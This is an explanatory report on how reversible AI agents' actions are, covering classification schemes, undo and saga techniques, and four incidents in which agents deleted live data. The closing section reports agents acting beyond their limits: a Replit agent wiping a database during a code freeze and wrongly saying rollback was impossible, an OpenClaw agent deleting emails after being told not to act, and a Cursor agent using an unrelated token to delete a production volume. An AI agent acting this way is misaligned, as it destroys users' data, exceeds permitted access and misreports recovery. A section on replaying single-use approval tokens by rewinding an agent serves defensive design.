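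The R4 policy still allows an action if a person authorises it. The software that accompanies the preprint applies the table less strictly to the safest actions. By default, it asks about R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the client's existing rules in force for R0 and R1, so a client that already asks about everything will keep asking.

Reversibility is separate from severity. Refunds of €5 and €50,000 can belong to the same reversibility class. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that a compensable action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A company still needs spending limits and restricted permissions.

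The classifier applies written rules and doesn't use a language model. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest possible effect. A rule can lower the class when the values in the call match a narrow form that someone has declared safe. The first word of a database query isn't enough for such a rule, because a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading rows, may still call a function that changes data. Any call the classifier doesn't recognise is R4 unless trusted hints place it lower. Another system, POLAR, instead searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a call before it allows the call.

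A company can also lower an action's class by changing the environment. An otherwise irreversible edit to a private file can become R1 if the company saves the prior state before each call and declares how to restore it. If the save fails, the original class applies again. The classifier checks that someone has confirmed the copy, but doesn't make or test it. The preprint's recovery experiments also showed that restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work. No override can lower the class of a disclosure, because restoring a backup doesn't change what people have already learned.

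### Four classes and the reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) presents a similar scale for a different problem, that of users changing their instructions while an agent is partway through a task. It sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The paper defines idempotent actions as those that don't change the outside world. The protocol uses the word more broadly, for any call that is safe to repeat, which can include a deletion.

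The two scales agree on the simple cases. Reading a file counts as idempotent on Zhai and colleagues' scale and as R0 on Waghmare and Sufi's. A booking that the agent can cancel for a fee is compensable on the first scale and fits R2 on the second. Zhai and colleagues' scale has no counterpart to R3, so an action that only an administrator can reverse has no obvious place among its four classes.

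The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. If the retailer's agent gives the customer the wrong delivery date, a second message probably repairs most of the harm, but if it gives her another customer's address, a correction doesn't remove the address from her inbox. A rule based only on the action "send email" can't distinguish these cases. The stricter class is safer when nobody has checked the content, but it means asking a person about every routine reply.

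Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of all available tools)

Suppose the retailer's agent has five tools: find an order, save a draft, update a status, send an email and delete a record without a backup. If the status update is reversible, three of the five tools count, and the ratio is 0.6. If the company removes the email tool and has a clerk send the drafts, the ratio rises to 0.75.

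The ratio rests on the argument that a cleverer agent still can't escape the consequences of what it has already done. If new instructions conflict with a reversible action, the agent can undo it. If they conflict with a compensable action, the agent has to compensate for it. If they conflict with an irreversible action, nothing the agent does can fully satisfy them. These results follow directly from the definitions, but they show that a company can reduce the harm from mistakes by changing its tools or workflow, for example by adding a cancellation function or putting irreversible steps last.

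The ratio is a weaker guide to how often trouble will occur. Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent taking *n* actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)*n* of them to have unavoidable costs. But the ratio counts tools, so this holds only if the agent uses the tools with unavoidable costs at least in proportion to their number. An agent with three lookup tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.75. If it makes 19 lookups and sends one email, the formula predicts at least five actions with unavoidable costs, but there is only one. The ratio also gives equal weight to a tool that sends a receipt and one that wires money abroad.

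Their experiment offers partial support. Agents planned events, arranged travel or published a report with simulated tools, and the researchers varied which tools were available to produce ratios from 0.25 to 1. They changed the instructions partway through each task, and a language model graded the results from 1 to 5. They mainly compared an agent that undid its work back to the first conflicting step with one that undid everything and started again. The first agent earned about the same grade as the second (3.07 against 3.17) and discarded far fewer completed steps (0.78 per run against 11.41). As an upper bound, the researchers also ran an agent that knew the final instructions from the start. The agent that undid only part of its work scored 0.19 points below that bound at a ratio of 1, and 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points below it at ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The gap was therefore smallest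 when every action was reversible, but it shrank as the ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

### What a registry of 536 tools contains

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, including those for the payment service Stripe and the code-hosting site GitHub. They labelled 333 tools (62.1%) R0, 31 (5.8%) R1, 18 (3.4%) R2, 39 (7.3%) R3 and 115 (21.5%) R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something are therefore in R4, the irreversible class.

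This figure counts tools, while Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' calls appeared irreversible counts calls, so the two do not necessarily conflict. An agent can call a search tool a hundred times for each message it sends. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect, so a database tool is R4 even if an agent uses it mostly for reversible edits.

To compare their labels with the protocol's hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. They classed read-only tools as R0 and any other tools that reach outsiders as R4. Of the rest, they classed destructive tools as R3 and non-destructive ones as R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of the hints covers compensation.

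Usable hints were available for 481 tools. The classes based on these hints matched the registry's for 363 tools and differed for 118, or 24.5%. The hints gave the higher class for 85 of those 118 tools and the lower class for 33. Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read data. Of the 178 tools that the registry lists as able to change something, the hints gave the same class for 83, or 47%.

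If a company requires approval from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry disagree about whether 61 tools need it. For 41 of them, the hints would require approval where the registry would not, adding delay. The other 20 would run without approval under the hints but need it under the registry. Servers label ten of those 20 read-only, while the registry labels them R4. If the registry is right about those ten, a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would take irreversible actions without asking anyone.

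The registry's accuracy is uncertain because its labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi, a coauthor of the preprint, was the only person who reviewed a sample of them. He rated 148 of the 150 tools he considered, leaving out two Stripe tools for lack of evidence. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Registry label | Tools Sufi rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
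|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |

The overall match was 51%, but it varied widely between classes. Sufi mostly agreed about which tools change nothing and which are irreversible. However, he upheld only one of the 31 R1 labels, which allow an agent to change data without asking first. A company that adopted the registry as it stands would be relying on the least supported labels to decide which changes its agents can make without approval.

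The review was also far from independent. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, rating a browser search tool R0 and overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned to measure agreement among three people but did not do so, and they say the match rate is neither an estimate of accuracy nor proof that the classes are invalid. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are correct.

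### Eight ordinary actions

The table below applies Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to eight common actions on a business automation platform. The classes are illustrative and don't come from their registry. A company would have to check each class against its own platform.

| Action | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | R1 | R4 if the platform sends drafts automatically |
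| Update a field | R1 if the platform keeps the old value | R3 if only an administrator can change it back |
| Merge two customer records | R3 | R1 if the agent can restore both originals and everything linked to them |
| Delete a record | R4 without a backup | R3 if an administrator can restore it; R1 if the agent can |
| Issue a refund | R3 | R2 if the agent can still cancel the payment for a known fee |
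| Revoke a user's access | R3 | Stays R3 even if restoring access takes one click |
| Email a customer | R4 | Lower if the recipient is a colleague |
| Post to a public page | R4 | R1 if the page is still a private draft |

The arguments in a tool call can matter more than the tool itself. An agent might use the same update tool to correct a supplier's phone number or to replace the supplier's bank details. The first change is easy to reverse. After the second, the next payment run may send money to the wrong account, and the company then depends on a bank or the recipient to return it. A single label for the tool would mark both updates as dangerous or both as safe. Rules that check the field name can distinguish them, but only if someone has listed the risky fields.

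Deletion ranges from R1 to R4 depending on who can restore the record. The class can also change over time. If a platform keeps deleted records for 30 days, an agent can't undo its mistake after that. Merging two customer records is harder to reverse than it looks because staff may add orders and notes to the combined record. Somebody then has to decide which customer each new entry belongs to, even if the platform has saved both originals.

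A refund is R3 in the table, even though the amount is known, because the recipient may not return the money. Zhai and colleagues are stricter and treat settled payments as irreversible. Using a refund to undo a charge can also go wrong. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the payment service doesn't respond. If the agent charges her again, she may pay twice. If it refunds her and the first charge never went through, the company has given money away. Trofimov and Novikov call this second error an orphaned compensation. To avoid it, the agent must be able to check whether the original charge succeeded.

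The preprint places all changes to access in R3, even though revoked access can be granted again. An employee who is locked out during payroll may miss a deadline before anyone restores the account, and an agent that removes its own permissions can't give them back. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines actions that need a person for recovery with categories, such as access, that they always treat with caution.

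Many platforms send notifications when a field changes. If the retailer's agent sets an order to "cancelled", the platform may email the customer within seconds. Waghmare and Sufi class such a change by whether the field itself is recoverable and treat the notification as incidental, so the update could remain R1. A reviewer who counts the email as a disclosure would choose R4. The preprint lists assumptions about outside observation among the reasons Sufi's ratings differed from the registry's.

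The stricter reading seems better when the recipient is likely to act on the message. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who responds to an offer that the company later withdraws. The withdrawal succeeds, but the agent cannot undo the supplier's response. The same problem arises when a customer shops elsewhere after an order is cancelled, but not when an internal alert reports a changed phone number. To tell these cases apart, a company has to know which workflows are attached to each field, and the tool's label doesn't include that information.

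Some harms come from a combination of actions. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking succeeds, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight for a trip that won't take place. Trofimov and Novikov argue that reversibility can't be reduced to one scale, since it also matters whether an action is safe to repeat, whether its order relative to other actions changes the result, and when outsiders can see its effects.

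The protocol's hints are currently set for each tool and stay the same whatever values the agent sends. The Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations, chartered in April 2026, is considering whether hints should be able to change between calls and whether a few well-defined hints would work better than a richer vocabulary. The group can only make recommendations, so a company that wants its agents to treat a phone number differently from a bank account has to write that rule itself.

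## Drafts, backups and undo

A company can move an action into a safer class by changing the software that carries it out. Deleting the daughter's customer record, for instance, moves from R4 (irreversible) to R1 (exactly undoable) if the platform only hides the record and lets the agent restore it.

Most techniques in the table either delay an action's effect or save the data needed to reverse it. Request keys instead stop a repeated request from taking effect twice.

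| Technique | What it saves | Who can restore or cancel | For how long | What it can't bring back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or staging area | The proposed change, kept apart from live data | Anyone who can edit or discard the draft | Until someone publishes it | Text that nobody saved; anything after publication |
| Cancel window | The request, waiting to run | Anyone with access to the queue | Usually minutes or hours | Anything after the window closes |
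| Soft deletion | The record, hidden from users | The agent or an administrator, depending on permissions | The retention period | Records past that period; changes that other systems made in response |
| Snapshot | A copy of the data at one moment | Whoever controls the backups | As long as the copy exists | Work that people did after the copy |
| Version history | Every saved version | Anyone who may write to the file or record | As long as the platform keeps old versions | Changes between saved versions; what readers have learned |
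| Request key | The key and the result of the first request | Not applicable | As long as the server keeps the key | The effect of the first request |

### Holding an action back

A draft is the simplest form of undo, since discarding it leaves nothing to repair. A staging area similarly keeps new records apart from live ones until someone accepts them. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes one at a cleaning company, where employees upload forms for finished jobs and an agent decides whether each form should update an existing record or create a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and affect what the company pays out. CJ Combs, a consultant on the project, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer and looks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee gets a notification and can undo the mistake.

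A draft can be lost when a browser tab closes if the page hasn't saved it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by entering text into web forms in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closing the tab and trying to recover the text. If the page had saved every change in the browser's local storage, the full text returned in all three browsers. If the page had saved nothing, reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor (one with formatting buttons) was lost in all three.

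These results matter for agents that use the same screens as a clerk, because such an agent might close a tab to tidy up and lose a colleague's half-written reply. Even locally saved text didn't return when the researchers opened the form in a separate browser profile, so a clerk probably couldn't recover it from another computer. A platform that saves drafts on its own server should avoid both problems, although the experiments didn't include one.

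A cancel window delays an action that the agent has already requested. Suppose the retailer holds each of its agent's emails for 15 minutes. During that time the clerk can delete the email as if it were a draft, but unlike a draft, it goes out if nobody responds. If the clerk checks the queue once an hour and the agent writes at a steady pace, she will see only a quarter of the emails in time. The window therefore needs to be longer than the usual gap between checks, which makes it a poor fit for urgent messages.

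### Keeping the old state

Soft deletion hides a record instead of erasing it. This protects against a mistaken delete request, but not against an agent that can also empty the recycle bin, so a company should not give the agent that permission. Restoring a record also may not reverse changes the deletion caused in other systems. If a retailer's mailing system removed a customer from its list when her record disappeared, restoring the record may not resubscribe her.

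Snapshots and version histories cover changes as well as deletions. A snapshot copies the data at one moment, while a version history keeps each saved state. A company can also save only the data it is about to change. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use a fixed script, rather than an agent, for critical tasks such as updating a database or deleting dormant accounts. The agent can still coordinate the work. Before the script changes anything, it can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

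### Restoring old data without erasing new work

Suppose an agent enters a wrong phone number for a supplier at nine, and a colleague updates the supplier's payment terms at eleven. Restoring a snapshot from before nine corrects the phone number but also erases the new payment terms.

Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test three ways of handling this. They made an edit on the agent's behalf, sometimes added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. The simplest method restored the whole earlier file. A more cautious method restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the current file to remove the agent's change and leave the rest alone.

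| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | Agent's edit removed; later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | No restoration; later work kept |

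The results were the same for all four versions of the test file. The whole-file snapshot erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. The merge worked when the two edits were in different places. When they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve, which is slower but loses nothing.

The same method works for a database record if the undo step includes a condition. In tests with SQLite, a small database program, the researchers saved the old value of a row before the agent changed it. To undo the change, they wrote the old value back only if the row still held the agent's value. In the late-delivery example, the undo step would be "set the status back to 'in transit' if it is still 'replacement due'". This left later changes to other rows intact, and if someone had since changed the same row, the newer value stayed. The database's own rollback command could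 not undo the changes, because the agent's tool had already made each one final before reporting back.

Other undo commands had gaps that aren't obvious from their names. Dropping a newly created table normally returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, which is harmless in most settings. The result was worse when someone had added a row to the new table before the undo, because dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the undo would have passed as a perfect recovery in a test that only compared the data before and after.

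Git, the version-control program, had similar exceptions. Its documented command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. During a merge, it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this mistake.

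The scenarios were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. The edits were also made one after another, so the tests don't cover two people saving at the same moment. Still, the tests suggest that it is more useful for a company to ask what an undo function does to work people did after the action being undone than to ask whether the function exists.

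Saving copies may also do little to reduce approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents on standard tests, mostly customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Saving a copy before eligible changes to private files removed only one of them. The replay simulated copies only for additions to files, and customer service mostly involves orders, bookings and accounts. To reduce approvals there, a company would need a reliable way to undo changes to those records.

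### Commercial rollback products

Several companies sell tools for recovering from AI agents' mistakes. Rubrik, which makes backup and security software, released a "rewind" function in August 2025. It takes snapshots of the systems that Rubrik's Agent Cloud monitors and can roll back an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. But Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

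Cassidy, Rubrik's security chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, makes the company's case for the product in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*. He argues that monitoring shows a company what an agent did and guardrails make accidents less likely, but neither restores the data afterwards. He has an interest in that conclusion, though it is hard to dispute. He says IT teams should be able to return to a clean state within minutes, but he gives no measurements and doesn't address what a rollback does to legitimate work people have done since the mistake.

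Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for company data, offers backups that no user, role or agent can alter or delete, not even the account's administrator. It does so because an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and those permissions extend to any backup kept in the same account under the same roles. PocketOS, a software company, lost its backups along with its live data. With Snowflake's backups, if an agent wipes a table it was allowed to change, a clean copy remains that the agent cannot touch.

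This protection also prevents anyone from correcting the copy. If a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, the data stays in the backup for as long as the backup exists. Anything entered between the last backup and the deletion is also lost, because the copy contains only the data that existed when the platform made it.

A company also has to know that recovery is possible. After an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025, it wrongly told him that nobody could restore the data. Replit recovered the database from a checkpoint. According to IT Brew, Replit then changed the agent to search the product's documentation before answering questions about recovery.

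### Why restoring an agent does not restore the outside world

An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from causing a repeated action. This is useful when a request succeeds but the reply gets lost, which is a common failure. The program attaches a unique key to the request, and the server stores the key with the result. If the program resends the request with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of acting again. A retailer that gets no reply after charging a customer can therefore resend the request without charging the customer twice.

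This protection works only if the program uses the same key both times, and an AI agent may not. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and transfers the money. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The software automatically restores the agent from a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved just before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it makes up a new reference number and pays again. The bank treats the two transfers as unrelated, so Bob receives $1,000.

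After such a restart, an ordinary program would usually send the same request again, but a language model writes a new one. The new request can have different wording and numbers even with the randomness setting at zero, because of small rounding differences in the chips that run the model.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scenario on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that rejected duplicate reference numbers. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 trials without a restore did. The researchers deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test doesn't measure how often such badly timed restores happen. It also used only one model.

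Used approvals can become usable again in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token, a digital pass for that deletion. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token, then tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion went through in both attempts against a server that checked only whether the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

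Both problems can be fixed by keeping the crucial fact outside the agent. The used-token list does this for approvals. For payments, the platform can build the key itself from facts that don't change when the agent restarts, such as the order number and the type of payment, so a restored agent would send the same key as before. The company has to choose those facts carefully, because a key made only from the order number and the word "refund" would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

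Few agent products handle this by default. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used ones and found that none guaranteed each tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, and repeated charges after retries in n8n, a workflow platform. Some makers document the limit. The documentation for *rollbackToCheckpoint* in Koog, another agent framework, advises developers to register separate rollback tools for tools that have side effects.

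Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeats a request, the program would return the old result. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built the program yet, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could be wrong or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea by testing how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and it provides a working fix.

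Even on the agent's own computer, a checkpoint may not cover everything. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's chat history does not restore its files or running programs. Saving everything after each turn solves this, but uses too much computing power when many agents share a machine. If copying the whole environment takes few resources, an agent can experiment freely. *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (DAPLab, 2026) describes a tool from a Columbia University lab that lets an agent try several fixes in separate copies of its environment and keep the best. This suits code and test data, but not actions that affect customers, who are outside the copied environment.

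### Sagas

A company can't undo outside effects, such as those on a bank or a customer, so it needs a further step to make up for each one. Database researchers developed a method for this in the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, observed that long transactions tie up parts of the database and delay shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. If the series can't be completed, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the short ones that already succeeded.

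If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ are the compensating steps, a saga can run in two ways:

- If every step succeeds: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- If step *j* fails: T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose a customer orders the last blender in stock for €80. The retailer reserves the blender, charges her card, hands the parcel to a carrier and emails her that it has shipped.

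| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the blender | Release it | Nothing in the stock record | Reversed |
| 2. Charge €80 | Refund €80 | Two entries on her statement, and perhaps a card fee for the retailer | Compensated |
| 3. Ship the parcel | Recall it, or pay for its return | Postage, and the loss of the blender if she keeps it | Compensated, if the carrier or customer cooperates |
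| 4. Send the confirmation | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have acted on it | Neither |

If the carrier refuses the parcel because it doesn't deliver to the customer's address, step 3 fails and step 4 never runs. The retailer refunds the €80 and then releases the blender, which leaves the stock correct but the customer disappointed.

The outcome is worse if the retailer sends the confirmation straight after payment, because it then has to tell her that the parcel isn't coming, and by then she may have given away her old blender. Steps that can't be compensated therefore belong after every step that might fail. Customers expect to hear something soon after paying, so the retailer could first send an email saying only that it has received the order, which remains true whatever happens next.

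Even the reservation is less reversible than the table suggests. Other people can use the database between the steps of a saga and see its unfinished results. While the blender was reserved, another shopper may have seen "sold out" and bought one elsewhere, so the reservation wasn't fully reversible by the test for R1.

Compensating steps can also fail. A refund may not go through if the customer has closed her account, and a retry needs the same protection against duplicates as the original charge. A company has to decide in advance who handles the case when compensation fails, rather than leave the agent to improvise a decision about money.

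### Sagas for agents: SagaLLM

In a conventional saga, programmers write every step and its compensation beforehand, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the system has to track each step and how to compensate for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) presents a system that records the inputs, the result, the agent's reasoning and the compensating action for each operation. It also records the dependencies between operations, so that it can work out which others to cancel when one fails. Separate agents with short, narrow instructions check the plan against its constraints.

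The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, with two flights, two hotels and a train. If the return flight is unavailable, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, the last "with applicable fees". Compensation therefore costs money, and an agent that cancels four good bookings because the fifth failed may spend more than a person who looks for another flight home. A company would do well to limit what an agent may spend on compensation without asking.

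The experiments provide little evidence of how well the compensation works. Chang and Geng gave four planning problems to four models that were current in March 2025, and they describe the resulting schedules but report no success rates. In one problem, friends were travelling to a wedding when an accident near the airport tripled travel times at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Getting past events wrong is a serious fault in an agent that must know what to undo.

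Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, if less refined. Their evidence supports keeping a permanent record of completed actions outside the model. It doesn't show how often an agent would successfully cancel real bookings, because the problems were about schedules.

### Undo and retry: STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that repairs faults in cloud software. It divides the work among agents that detect a fault, diagnose it, try to repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The repair agent may take only actions that have a corresponding undo. If it tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

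The system treats each repair attempt as a transaction of up to 20 commands. It measures the severity of the problem before and after with a weighted sum:

μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (violated service agreements) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

If the severity μ is no higher after the attempt than before it, the changes stay. If μ has risen, or the whole system has crashed, the undo agent works backwards through a list of commands and restores what each one changed. Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule, the severity between attempts can never exceed its starting level. The proof follows almost directly from its assumptions, including that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

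The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one illustration, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the two higher values, but customers using the service in those minutes would experience the increased severity.

Undo made a large difference in the tests. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a standard problem set.

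| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying alone solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each new attempt started from the mess left by the last one. With undo, every attempt started from the original fault. Undo therefore made the agent more effective as well as safer, and retries took less time. The sample is small, with each of the 13 problems accounting for almost eight percentage points, but a gap of six problems is hard to attribute to luck alone.

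The results on a second set, ITBench, are weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 problems, but Chen and colleagues found that in eight ITBench problems the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected component. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is impractical in complex systems, especially when other applications or outside parties are involved. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists this kind of rollback among the practices for making agents reliable, but finds that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

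A business automation platform lacks two things that STRATUS relies on. An agent there seldom has exclusive access to the data, because colleagues and other workflows change records all day, and undoing the agent's changes in bulk could erase theirs. The platform also has no equivalent of μ for most of its work. When a cloud service breaks, alerts go off within minutes and trigger the undo. When the retailer's agent deletes the daughter's record, every system keeps running normally, and the first sign of trouble may be her phone call six weeks later, after a 30-day retention period has ended.

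## How agents deleted live data, and which permissions would have stopped them

Permissions limit what an agent can do before it acts, while undo helps only afterward, and only if someone notices in time. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live data that their users wanted to keep. All four agents were given written instructions meant to prevent this kind of damage, but the systems that received their delete requests carried them out anyway. Three of the agents were writing code or managing servers rather than doing office work, but a business automation platform faces the same problem when an agent sends a valid delete request to a customer database.

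### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent still ran commands that wiped the app's database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

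Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent with access to test data also had access to live data without needing a special password. Heise also reports that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* dates the deletion to July 18, but Lemkin, posting that day, describes it as part of what happened "yesterday", which points to July 17. A rollback restored the data. The agent had wrongly ruled out a rollback, although The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described the feature.

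On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company had started giving apps separate databases for development and production, the live version that customers use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. It can edit the development database and, for most apps, read an up-to-date copy of the live data. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes, such as new or deleted columns, to production. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. An agent's mistake can therefore still delete live data, but only if a person approves it. This risk is easy to miss when a column is renamed, because Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

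### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

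Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and an interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describe what happened:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found an empty list and started creating systems that already existed, until he stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
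3. He copied an archive of his Terraform files from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one, so the list now described the live course site.
4. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and suggested `terraform destroy`. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swapped file, thought the suggestion made sense and let the command run.

The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The agent was using the AWS access on Grigorev's laptop, and he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts.

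AWS still had a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see, and it used that copy to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. To get a fast response, he had to upgrade to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill.

The deletion took place at about 11 p.m. on February 26, and Fortune (2026) covered it on March 18. Fortune attributes it to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the swapped state file caused the clean-up to delete the live site. Grigorev blames himself rather than the model. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

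### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she then connected her main inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

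The failure happened during "compaction", according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. Agent software replaces earlier messages with a shorter version when a conversation gets too long for the model to process. Dataconomy reports that Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the messages she sent telling the agent to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

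Yue asked the agent only for a recommendation, which required read-only access to her mail, but its connection to her account also let it delete messages. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* dates her post about the incident to February 23. LatestLY's headline says the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the article refers to hundreds of messages, some of them archived rather than deleted. It's unclear whether she recovered the deleted ones.

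### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the day after the deletion. He wrote that the agent, running in the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

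1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for a Railway token, a digital key that lets a program send requests, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

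The volume held the production database. Its backups were stored with it and disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

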